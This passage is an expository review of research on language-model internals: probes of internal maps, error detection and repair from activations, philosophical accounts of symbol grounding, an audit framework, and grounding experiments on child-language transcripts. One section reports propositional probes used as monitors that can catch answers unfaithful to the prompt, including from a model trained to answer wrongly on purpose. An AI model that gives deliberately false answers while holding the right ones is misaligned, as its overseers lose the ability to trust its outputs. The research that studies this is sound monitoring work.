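Matsutani and colleagues found that a longer prompt can get models to use the map more. They put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. Every demonstration assigned the words differently, so the model couldn't reuse an answer from an earlier one. Accuracy on the two-step rule rose in nine models from seven families, even when the demonstrations used grids of a different shape from the one in the question.

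The map didn't improve. To measure it, they trained a probe that reduces each word's activation to a point z, with two coordinates for an ordinary grid, and estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours from the distance between their points:

p = σ(β − ‖z(u) − z(v)‖²)

The function σ turns a number into a probability, and β is a fitted constant. At a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the AUROC on the 4-by-4 grid was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The Dirichlet energy of the walk also stayed about the same. An AUROC of 0.78 is well above guessing but far below that of a perfect map, so the models had only part of the right information even before the demonstrations.

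The demonstrations did change where the map was. An overlap score compares the planes found by two probes, and is 1 for identical planes and 0 for planes at right angles. In the last layer, the planes found with no demonstrations and with 16 had an overlap of only 0.19, while those found with 16 and with 32 had an overlap of 0.88. A probe trained on short prompts would have given a worse reading on long ones, even though the map was still there.

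The researchers ran 20 rounds of the repeated erasure described earlier to test whether the models used the map more in its new position. The table shows how much erasing the map or random subspaces lowered the log probability of the correct answer on the 4-by-4 grid.

| Model | No demonstrations: map erased | No demonstrations: random | 16 demonstrations: map erased | 16 demonstrations: random |
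|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Across these three models and five kinds of grid, erasing the map did more damage than the random erasure in one of 15 cases without demonstrations and in nine with 16 demonstrations. Relative to the random erasure, the damage increased in all 15 cases, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. But the random erasure did less damage in every case once there were demonstrations, and the absolute damage from erasing the map increased in only eight. The models probably came to rely on the map more, but the effect is modest, and Matsutani and colleagues describe the models' use of the map as partial.

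Two other measurements fit this explanation. With more demonstrations, the models' representations of the words in the example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the grid weakened, reflected the grid better. When answering, the models also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the example pairs.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the models learning to eliminate words that have already appeared in the examples. When the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen models did nearly as well. Three newer commercial models did much better with the real walk than with the shuffled one, which elimination can't explain. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning. However, the erasure tests covered only open models, so the strongest evidence from accuracy and the evidence from interventions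 come from different models.

A map that contributes little to the answer after one prompt can contribute more after another, even though the model's weights are the same and the map is no better. The earlier failures therefore show only that the map is inert for a particular model and prompt. The original finding still describes what happens by default, and in the smaller models demonstrations only partly overcome this inertness.

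### Reading facts that the model misreports

A model can also misreport simple facts stated in its prompt. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tried to recover such facts from the activations of Tulu-2, a 13-billion-parameter model. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should return the statements that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. To do this, it has to match each job with the right person as well as detect the four words.

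They use separate linear probes for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe reads every token and returns either a value, such as "Greg" or "nurse", or nothing. To match the values, they look for a binding subspace, in which the activations for a person and that person's job are similar. They start from a prompt about two people and edit the activations until the model can only guess which attribute belongs to whom. They then add a small change x to a name's activation and a small change y to an attribute's, and measure F(x, y), the model's average probability of giving the right answer. The matrix

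H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

shows which pairs of changes restore the connection. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough. Exchanging two names' components in those directions made the model exchange their attributes in its answers, so the subspace passed a causal test before the researchers used it for reading. The final step assigns each attribute to the name it most resembles within the subspace.

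The probes learned from simple template sentences but also worked on short stories and, less accurately, on Spanish translations. In three situations they stayed closer to the text than the model's answers did:

- The prompt began with "Always answer the opposite."
- The researchers had trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly.
- The text gave people genders that went against stereotypes about their jobs, such as a male nurse and a female CEO.

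The first two results are less surprising than the third. A model needs some record of the right answer to give the opposite, or to be wrong on purpose every time. In the third case, nothing told the model to get the genders wrong, and the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased. So some of the error must arise while the model is connecting people with their attributes, before it answers the question. A monitor that relied on the probes would have missed that part of the error. Feng and colleagues say that such probes can provide evidence that an answer is unfaithful to the text, but warn against using them to certify that an answer is faithful.

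### Detecting and repairing the wrong answer

If the activations sometimes contain a better answer than the output, comparing the two should help find mistakes. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this on 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model then had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were new every time, so the model couldn't answer from memory. A linear probe read the answer from the residual stream at the end of the prompt.

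On the questions a model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. When the researchers kept the list but asked about a different noun, the probe's answer changed to match, so it wasn't just naming the most recent action. For most models, the probe also failed on most of the mistakes, and those cases show no sign that the model had the right answer in a form a linear probe can read.

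The error detector gives each answer the score

c = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe and the model agree, −1 if they don't)

If the probe is 90% confident in the model's answer, c is 0.9. If it is 90% confident in a different answer, c is −0.9. This signed score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence, by 0.079 in AUROC. The probe's confidence without the sign added almost nothing, because the probe can be just as confident when the model is wrong. But a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers did nearly as well as c without requiring a probe, and the difference of 0.025 could be due to chance.

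Disagreement also shows which way to correct the answer. The researchers calculated the average activation for each action word, μ, and edited the activation h whenever the probe and the model disagreed:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ (μ(probe) − μ(model)) / ‖μ(probe) − μ(model)‖

The edit moves the activation from the model's answer towards the probe's. α sets the size of the edit and was 0.5 here. This test used a list of six pairs and a longer distraction. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. The table gives percentages for six of them. The last column shows the result of moving the activation towards the true answer instead of the probe's.

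| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired if the target is the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 75 | 67 | 93 | 94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49 | 76 | 63 | 89 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 47 | 29 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 42 | 31 | 64 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25 | 29 | 10 | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89 | 90 | 52 | 94 | 100 |

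Random edits of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of wrong answers, so the direction of the edit matters. The last column separates two reasons why edits fail. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving towards the true answer nearly always works, but the probe often picks the wrong target, and its edits make over a third of the right answers wrong. In DeepSeek-Coder, even edits towards the true answer repair few mistakes, so editing that layer gives little control over the output.

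This repair copies the probe's answer into the model's output, so it can't do much where the probe is unreliable. In a second implementation with a fixed layer, it repaired at most 19% of mistakes in four small models from outside the Pythia family. The probe also did little better than guessing on a model's mistakes when a later instruction changed one of the pairs, which is common in real work. Ravulapalli and colleagues present the method as a test of what the activations contain, and cite two studies of other tasks in which similar edits failed to correct errors.

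### Between the activations and the answer

A probe score measures how often information is available, and reliability also depends on what the model does with it:

P(right) = P(available) × P(right | available) + P(unavailable) × P(right | unavailable)

If the necessary information is available for 90% of questions, and the model correctly answers 60% of those and 10% of the others, it will be right 55% of the time. In the experiments with demonstrations, a developer who looked only at the probe's results would have seen no progress.

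Even when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the comparison doesn't show where the failure happens. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point with a model that has two possible answers. Say its scores for them are (5, 1) when the first is correct and (5, 4) when the second is. The model always chooses the first. On each of its mistakes a probe can find the right answer in the residual stream, but one can find it just as easily in the scores, by checking whether the second number is 1 or 4. No information has disappeared before the output, and the model has only ranked the answers wrongly. In general,

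H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer, Z, given the final residual stream R, the scores S or the model's choice Ẑ. In the example the first two are zero. To find out whether information disappears between the residual stream and the scores, a researcher has to train one decoder on each and compare them on the same questions.

Correcting the ranking of the first token may not be enough to correct an answer longer than one token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied questions that models answer wrongly even though the correct answer can be decoded from their intermediate activations. For most of the models, raising the support for the correct first token to the level typical of successful answers made it the top-ranked token in most failures. However, most of the full answers were still wrong.

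A probe may also find the parts of a solution when the model has not combined them. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. Probes identified the items that belong in the correct solution better than they predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. The probes did best with four candidate items and worse as the number grew. The paper does not conclude that the models had already solved the task internally, since a correct solution needs all the right items at once.

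## What grounded could mean, and how a claim could be audited

Even if a language model passed every test described so far, someone could still ask whether its internal state for "Paris" is about the city or only about how people use the word. The answer depends on what connects a state to the thing it is about, and philosophers have proposed several incompatible accounts of this connection. Some accounts suggest experiments, but under others an experiment would settle little.

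### When an internal state counts as a representation

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for deciding whether a probe has found a representation of a property. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains them, the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

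Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats probes as evidence that activations carry information in a similar way. But every effect carries information about its cause, so *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) also requires the system to use the information, as a person does when they see smoke and look for the fire. Interventions test whether the system uses it.

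The possibility of error is harder to test. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a strict sense, in which a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is raining, so a state can't be wrong. A looser, statistical sense allows exceptions, but doesn't by itself explain what makes them mistakes. This is Fodor's problem about the state that responds to dogs and to badly lit horses.

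Many philosophers explain how a representation can be wrong by appealing to function. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it. Similarly, evolution kept some neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges. In the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see edges that aren't there, these neurons respond as if the edges were there. They misrepresent the drawing because their function is to detect real edges.

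If this is right, probes and interventions can't establish everything that representation requires. When researchers edited the Othello model's internal representation of the board, the model chose moves that fit the edited board rather than the actual one. Whether its internal state was mistaken depends on what that state is for, which depends on how it came about.

Some philosophers leave the possibility of error out of their criteria for diagnosing representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the criteria don't need it, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The paper also objects to tying the criteria to one task, because this makes claims about representation less general. For example, the same code for location might count as a representation when the model answers one question but not another.

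### Connection through the senses

Harnad's answer to his symbol grounding problem was to connect symbols to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this connection as relying on two kinds of internal representation. Iconic representations are transformed versions of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. Categorical representations keep only the features that stay constant across examples, such as those that distinguish horses from other animals. The word "horse" is grounded if it is connected to these representations. Words can also be grounded indirectly, since someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. But some words have to be grounded directly, because otherwise the learner could only define words using other ungrounded words.

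This account can be tested by showing the system new objects through a camera and checking whether it can sort them under its own words. A text-only model can't take this test. If it were later given a camera and could match its words to what it saw without any labelled examples, that would suggest that text had already supplied much of the connection between words and objects. The picture-matching experiment by Schnaus and colleagues is a small step toward such a test. But a follower of Harnad could reply that the words became grounded only when the model was given pictures.

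Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the account connects words only to sensory representations, which are also inside the system, so something still has to connect those representations to horses. If they represent horses because they resemble horses, then the resemblance grounds them. The objection shows that a camera isn't enough to explain how representations can be about things, but it doesn't show that a system could do without one.

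### Form without meaning

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against meaning in text-only models, using a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages mention, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its replies may look sensible, but nothing seems to connect its signal for "coconut" to coconuts. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from form alone.

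They also predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of the objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the argument has predicted performance poorly. In their retelling, the octopus's replies never expose it, yet many people still feel that its messages mean nothing. No reply could then count for or against that conclusion. Evidence would have to come from inside the system, for example from a state that determines the content of a message before the model generates the wording.

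Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that Bender and Koller's story is most persuasive to someone who already believes that only causal or informational links to the world can ground a representation. The replies to it therefore either find such links in text or offer a different kind of connection to the world.

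### A history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the links in text. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the feel of kicking |
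| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Asking "Which Paris do you mean?" |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | A chatbot's answer and a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations, which must also get their meaning from somewhere. Words such as "and" are a partial exception, because their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

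The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing it refers to, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Text can meet the first condition indirectly. People who have seen Paris write about it, and a model learns from what they write. Most people know about enriched uranium through a similar chain of testimony, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

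The function is harder to establish. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next token, and success depends only on the text. But most chatbots go through further training in which people compare answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who choose whichever of two answers contains more truth. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and favours internal states that help produce them. If training preserves a state because it carries information about where Paris is, then carrying that information is its function. The model can still get the location wrong, because a state can have a function without always fulfilling it.

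They argue more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. The Othello model is their main example. They expect this to work only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow strict rules as a game does.

The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that training on feedback, a fairly marginal stage, should determine whether a model's outputs have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that feedback only has to add a standard of success that depends on the world, not explain why models are impressive.

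In one thought experiment, a language model's randomly set weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that only the trained model has grounded states, because nothing ever selected the other model's states for anything. On their account, whether a model is grounded depends on its history, so no measurement of the finished model can settle the question.

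Measurements made during training could test what function an internal state has. Researchers could repeat the feedback stage with judges who ignore accuracy, and check whether the state that carries Paris's location weakens or disappears. They could also look at questions that most judges get wrong. Judges reward what they believe to be true, so if training strengthens a state that follows their mistakes, its function is to track the judges' opinions. Better answers after feedback are weaker evidence of a state's function, because a model could also improve by learning which kinds of sentence judges like.

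The account also implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. The image model CLIP connects pictures to words, but its training rewards only correct matches between pictures and captions. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent robot models that learn from images, language and movement together more interesting, because training keeps some of their internal states for helping to choose actions that work. They also raise the possibility that models' internal states don't correspond to human concepts at all, because their training histories are so unfamiliar. A probe trained on human labels could then score well while misdescribing what the model represents.

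### Maps that a model exploits

Williams examines a different connection, structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. The standard example is place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The pattern of connections among the cells therefore matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

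If a match were enough for one thing to represent another, almost anything would represent almost anything. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. A match can also be a side effect of another match. Language models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, but the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" already has much of that structure. The models may be using their match with word statistics, and they may match the colours only because the word statistics do.

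Williams therefore adds two requirements. The model's processing must respond to the relations between its internal states, and its success at a task must depend on how well those relations match the world. For the first, he cites a study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that maps a country to its capital. They took the vector from a prompt where the model answered "Warsaw" for Poland. Adding it in other prompts pushed the model towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. A model that works this way responds to at least one relation between its vectors.

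It is less clear whether success depends on the world, because a language model's task isn't obvious. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model that hasn't been retrained also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

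He suggests choosing between the two descriptions by looking at what stabilised the behaviour. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually food, so catching a pellet is a failure. Training on text stabilises probable continuations, so "Warsaw" is a success even after the move. Feedback from people supports other descriptions of the task. The structural account therefore also depends on training history, but it uses that history to define success and the correspondence to fix what the states are about.

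The most useful evidence would come from cases where the world and the text differ. Two towns might be far apart but often appear together in print, perhaps because of a famous treaty or a football rivalry. If the model's internal distance between them matches the map, and distorting that distance makes the directions it gives worse, then the match with the world explains its success at giving directions. If the distance instead reflects how often the towns appear together in print, the apparent map is a by-product of the text. Williams still considers it a live empirical possibility that text-only models represent the world.

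### Grounding borrowed from people

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argued that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult texts and interpret them, or write a prompt and interpret the string of tokens a model produces. People also have direct experience of the world, which the model's route does not include.

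They call the model's output sound in a situation h if

P(AI, h) ⊆ P(human, h)

The left side is the set of claims a person would read in the model's output, and the right side is the set of claims a well-informed person could infer from reliable texts. If the texts support "Paris is on the Seine" and the model adds that Paris is on the Rhine, the extra claim is outside the human set and counts as a hallucination. The standard is what people have written, so a model that repeats an error from reliable texts still counts as sound.

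On this view, the people who wrote a model's training text connected their words to the world by seeing, handling and arguing about things, and by being held responsible for what they said. The model learns the resulting patterns without those connections. Floridi and colleagues apply this to Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal too. They argue that even if some of a model's internal states track features of the world, they do so only because people had already grounded the text.

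The two sides agree about most of the facts, including that the model's connection to Paris runs through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in advance that the question is whether a state has meaning of its own, wherever that meaning came from, which is why they use uranium as an example. Floridi and colleagues can answer that a person who learns about uranium from a book already has a grounded vocabulary, which a model lacks. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a system can get all of its grounding second-hand.

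Evidence against the borrowing argument is harder to specify. Floridi and colleagues say that even a partial solution to the symbol grounding problem would require a system to develop its own causal and informational connections to the world. If a robot handled objects and learned that its training text was wrong about them, it would seem to have developed such connections. But they also say that robots and image models only process representations, such as sensor data and pixels, and lack the experiential access that people have. They make the same objection to experiments that report grounding inside models. If experience is what matters, evidence about a system's causal connections can't settle whether it is grounded. Human brains also work on signals from the senses, so the argument needs an independent reason why those signals give access to the world and a camera's do not.

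They regard hallucinations as a structural result of missing grounding, but a single hallucination is poor evidence that grounding is missing. People whose words are fully grounded also make things up, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account a grounded state can be wrong.

### An audit with a declared standard

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, leave open what makes a state meaningful. They propose a way to check a specific claim that a system is grounded, by comparing its symbols with a standard that the auditor declares beforehand. The version of 2 October 2026 uses these maps:

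Σ → R → M

Σ is the set of symbols, R the set of internal states and M the set of meanings. An encoder, Φ, turns symbols into internal states, and a readout, A, turns internal states into meanings. Together they give the meaning the system realises for a symbol σ:

g(σ) = A(Φ(σ))

The auditor chooses the intended meaning, I(σ), and a distance d between meanings. For "Paris", I(σ) could be the city's coordinates and d the distance in kilometres. An auditor interested in reasoning could instead choose the inferences that "Paris" supports, and one interested in social use could choose the commitments a speaker takes on by using the word. A system might pass under one choice and fail under another.

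The audit has five clauses, one of which has two parts.

| Clause | Question | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|
| G0, authenticity | Do the mechanisms belong to the system, and did it acquire them through its own learning or evolution? | The origin of each component |
| G1, preservation | Do single symbols mean what they should? | The error ε for single symbols |
| G2a, correlational faithfulness | Do combinations mean what they should? | The error ε for combinations |
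| G2b, etiological faithfulness | Does a chosen mechanism contribute to success, and did it persist for that reason? | The effect of disabling it, and evidence about its history |
| G3, robustness | How far does a meaning move when someone disturbs the input or the internal state? | The largest change for disturbances up to a given size |
| G4, compositionality | Do combinations follow from their parts, and do new ones work? | The deviation δ and the success rate β |

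The error for a symbol or combination is

ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))

For G2b, let M now stand for the chosen mechanism. Its average causal effect is

ACE(M) = average of [P(success with M on) − P(success with M off)]

For G3, the auditor finds the worst disturbance for each item and then reports a limit that a declared share of the items stay within. For G4, suppose a rule ∘ says how the meanings of two symbols should combine. The deviation is

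δ(σ₁σ₂) = d(g(σ₁σ₂), g(σ₁) ∘ g(σ₂))

This measure compares the combination with the system's own meanings for its parts, so a system that has the parts wrong can still combine them consistently. The success rate β is the share of combinations absent from training whose meanings in the system are within a tolerance τ of the intended ones.

The strict version of G0 concerns a mechanism's origin, and G2b concerns why it persisted, so a mechanism can pass one and fail the other. A dictionary that programmers wrote by hand fails the strict version of G0 but can pass G2b if they kept it because it improved results. A mechanism that a model learned by predicting text can pass the strict version of G0 and fail G2b for a task about the world.

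### Red, west, and red west

Quigley and Maynard try the audit on a small neural network that moves around a 10-by-10 plane. RED stands for a landmark at (8, 8) and BLUE for one at (2, 2). NORTH, SOUTH, EAST and WEST each stand for one step in that direction. The words combine by addition, so RED WEST means (8, 8) + (−1, 0) = (7, 8). They trained the network by reinforcement learning on the single words and on six of the eight colour-direction pairs, and held back BLUE EAST and RED WEST. A command succeeds if the network ends up within 0.5 of the target.

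The network places single words accurately. It puts RED at (8.034, 7.955), an error of 0.056, and the largest error for any word is 0.098, for WEST. The table shows one combination from training and the two new ones.

| Command | In training? | Target | Network's output | Error | Deviation from its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED NORTH | Yes | (8, 9) | (7.994, 8.938) | 0.062 | 0.011 |
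| BLUE EAST | No | (3, 2) | (2.769, 1.781) | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| RED WEST | No | (7, 8) | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 | 0.670 |

The network's response to RED WEST lands slightly too far from the target to succeed. The network places WEST at (−1.077, −0.062), so adding its own meanings for RED and WEST gives (6.957, 7.893), which is only 0.115 from the target. That is close enough to succeed, so the failure comes from how the network combines the words. Locating the failure required testing both the individual words and the final position. The audit doesn't show why the network departs from addition. Quigley and Maynard hypothesise that it memorised the trained combinations.

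With one success out of two new commands, β is 0.5. This depends heavily on the tolerance: both commands would pass at 0.6 and both would fail at 0.1. A second network, trained directly on the correct coordinates, passed both at a tolerance of 0.5, with errors of 0.458 and 0.337. But its outputs for those commands still differed from the sum of their parts by 0.458 and 0.334, compared with at most 0.057 on trained combinations, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it learned to add. These results come from single training runs of tiny networks tested on only two new commands, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how networks usually behave.

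In the robustness test, a disturbance of size 0.5 to the internal state could move the output by up to 0.840, enough to turn a success into a failure. Disturbances of the same size in random directions moved it by only 0.095 on average, so they made the network look much more stable than it is in the worst case.

### Whose readout is it?

In the grid world, the network learned its readout in training and uses it to choose where to go. Most measurements in language models use a readout from outside the model. In Gurnee and Tegmark's work on Llama-2, for example, the encoder is part of the model, but the readout is a probe, which is part of the measuring instrument.

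This matters because g combines the two, so an accurate position for Paris depends on both. Quigley and Maynard allow auditors to use such a readout but require them to record it as part of the instrument. Any result then holds only under that interpretation. A claim that presents the readout as the system's own fails G0. To show that the model itself interprets its activations as a location, researchers need evidence from the model's mechanisms, such as an intervention that changes its directions in the way a change of location should.

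A second audit, of the static word embeddings called word2vec, separates what the model learned from what the researchers did. Training produced a vector for each word, but word2vec has no procedure for combining these into a vector for a phrase, so Quigley and Maynard did this by adding the word vectors. Accurate phrase vectors would therefore not be evidence that word2vec can combine words.

### Why the history stayed uncertified

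G2b requires a mechanism to contribute to success now and to have persisted because of that contribution. In the grid world, the chosen mechanism was the part that takes in the second word. With it disabled, RED NORTH led to the same place as RED. The seven commands that had succeeded now failed, and the eighth, RED WEST, failed either way. The average effect was therefore 7/8, or 0.875, above the threshold of 0.10 that Quigley and Maynard had set.

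They still recorded the history as uncertified, meaning the evidence doesn't settle it either way. An experiment on a finished network shows what a mechanism does, but not why training kept it. The mechanism could be a by-product of something else that training rewarded. Training can also keep a mechanism for its contribution, even though a backup now hides the effect of disabling it.

The network earned reward for getting close to the target and a bonus for ending within 0.5 of it. The audit defines success by the 0.5 limit, but training may have kept the mechanism only because it brought the network closer. One control would be to retrain the network with a reward that depends only on the landmark and ignores the direction, but Quigley and Maynard did not do this. They also did not run the further comparison needed to separate the effect of the bonus from that of the reward for closeness.

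The word2vec audit has the same limitation. Shuffling which word had which vector reduced agreement with human judgements about which words are related from 78.7% to 49.5% of comparisons. The agreement therefore depends on the learned vectors, but they were trained to predict nearby words, so their agreement with people may be a side effect.

Treating training as natural selection also raises a theoretical difficulty, because selection keeps some variants and eliminates others, whereas training a neural network usually means repeatedly adjusting one set of weights. Quigley and Maynard say that an auditor who treats training as selection has to explain what the variants are and how training retains them.

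To certify the claim that feedback grounds a chatbot's internal states, the audit would require evidence that feedback about the truth helped to retain a particular mechanism. Improved accuracy is only part of that evidence. Researchers would also need training records, saved versions of the model from different stages, or the means to retrain it. Outsiders usually have none of these for a commercial model. A system may still be grounded without evidence of its history, but the audit can't certify the strongest claim about it.

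To test whether history makes a practical difference, Quigley and Maynard propose comparing a model trained to match images with captions and one trained by interacting with its surroundings. The two models, equally accurate on images and text, would do the same task in the world, with misleading cues from captions removed. Quigley and Maynard predict that disabling the relevant mechanism will do more damage in the interactive model, and that the mechanism in the caption-trained model will lose more of its effect when the cues are gone. Similar results in both models would weaken the case that interaction produces sturdier grounding.

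### Who chooses the standard

The main objection to the audit is that the auditor decides what the symbols are supposed to mean. A good score may then show only that the system fits the auditor's interpretation, when the original question was whether its symbols have meanings that don't depend on an interpreter.

Quigley and Maynard concede that declaring the standard doesn't remove this objection. They reply that declaring it lets others inspect the dependence and try a different standard. Changing the standard also changes nothing inside the system, just as changing a thermometer's scale doesn't change the temperature. The origin of the mechanisms and the deviation δ don't depend on the intended meanings, although δ does depend on the chosen distance and combination rule. The accuracy scores depend on the intended meanings directly, so they support a claim about grounding only as far as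 the auditor can justify the standard.

That is a fair description of what the audit can do, but the grid world shows how much it leaves open. Quigley and Maynard describe RED as the name of a landmark. Because the landmark never moves, treating RED as the name of the point (8, 8) instead would give the same score on every command. The network receives only the words, so if someone moved the landmark to (5, 5), it would still head for (8, 8), like the model that goes on answering "Warsaw". It would be badly wrong if RED means the landmark, and as accurate as before if RED means the point. Moving the landmark would show that the two standards differ, but the auditor would still have to argue for one of them.

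## Experiments that test for grounding

If a model connects a word to a thing, changing the thing should change how the model uses the word. Nobody could test the grid-world network this way, because it received only words. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave their models a scene along with the words, then changed what was in the scene.

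### One token for the thing, another for the word

The training text came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". Wu and colleagues gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The two tokens for "book" are unrelated numbers, so the model can't use the spelling to match them. The researchers also trained every model from random weights, so the models couldn't have learned the connection in earlier training.

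In one test, a note describes a child asking for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the probability of the spoken "book" as the next word, then replaced the book in the note with something else, such as a toy, and measured it again. They used surprisal, s = −log P, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. The grounding information gain is

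G = average of [s(word | different thing in scene) − s(word | same thing in scene)]

If "book" has a probability of 0.02 after a note about a book and 0.002 after a note about a toy, the gain is log(10), or 2.3. If the scene makes no difference, the gain is zero. The average covered 100 nouns, each with ten contexts and the other 99 nouns as replacements.

In the transformers, surprisal with the matching scene kept falling during training, while surprisal with a different scene soon levelled off. To check whether the models had just memorised which tokens often occur together, the researchers counted, for each word, how many 512-token stretches of the training text contained both of its tokens. Early in training, these counts increasingly predicted which words had a large gain, but they later became worse predictors even as the gain kept growing. So the gain doesn't depend only on how often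 the two tokens occur together. The models must still have learned the connection from patterns of occurrence in some broader sense, since the tokens are arbitrary and offer nothing else to learn from.

### The heads that carry the connection

To locate the connection in a 12-layer transformer, Wu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the loss's sensitivity to it. By this measure, the scene word's influence on the position just before the spoken word was strongest in layers 7 to 9. They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its total influence was from the scene word to that position. They then switched these heads off and compared the result with that of switching off the same number of random heads in each layer.

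| Training steps | Aggregate heads (average) | Surprisal, all heads on | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

With natural logarithms, the rise from 4.77 to 5.62 means that the word's typical probability fell by more than half. The researchers chose these heads because they appeared to influence this prediction, so some effect was expected. But switching off random heads had almost no effect, so the chosen heads do matter more for the prediction. Another group, the gather heads, collects information from earlier tokens at the scene word. Switching these off did not harm the prediction, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple that the scene word alone was enough.

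The connection barely formed in one-directional LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. Their small gain increasingly followed the co-occurrence counts. Wu and colleagues say the LSTMs failed because of this compression and because they can't look up an earlier token by its content. Compression alone can't explain the failure, because Mamba-2, a newer design that also has a fixed-size memory, did form the connection.

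### Does a described scene count as the world?

The scene notes are also text, written by people who decided what to mention. If the notes had been in French, a model would presumably have learned to predict "book" after "livre", perhaps with similar heads, which we would call translation. So on Harnad's account, the experiment connects symbols to other symbols. Wu and colleagues accept that one can view it as a study of "symbol binding".

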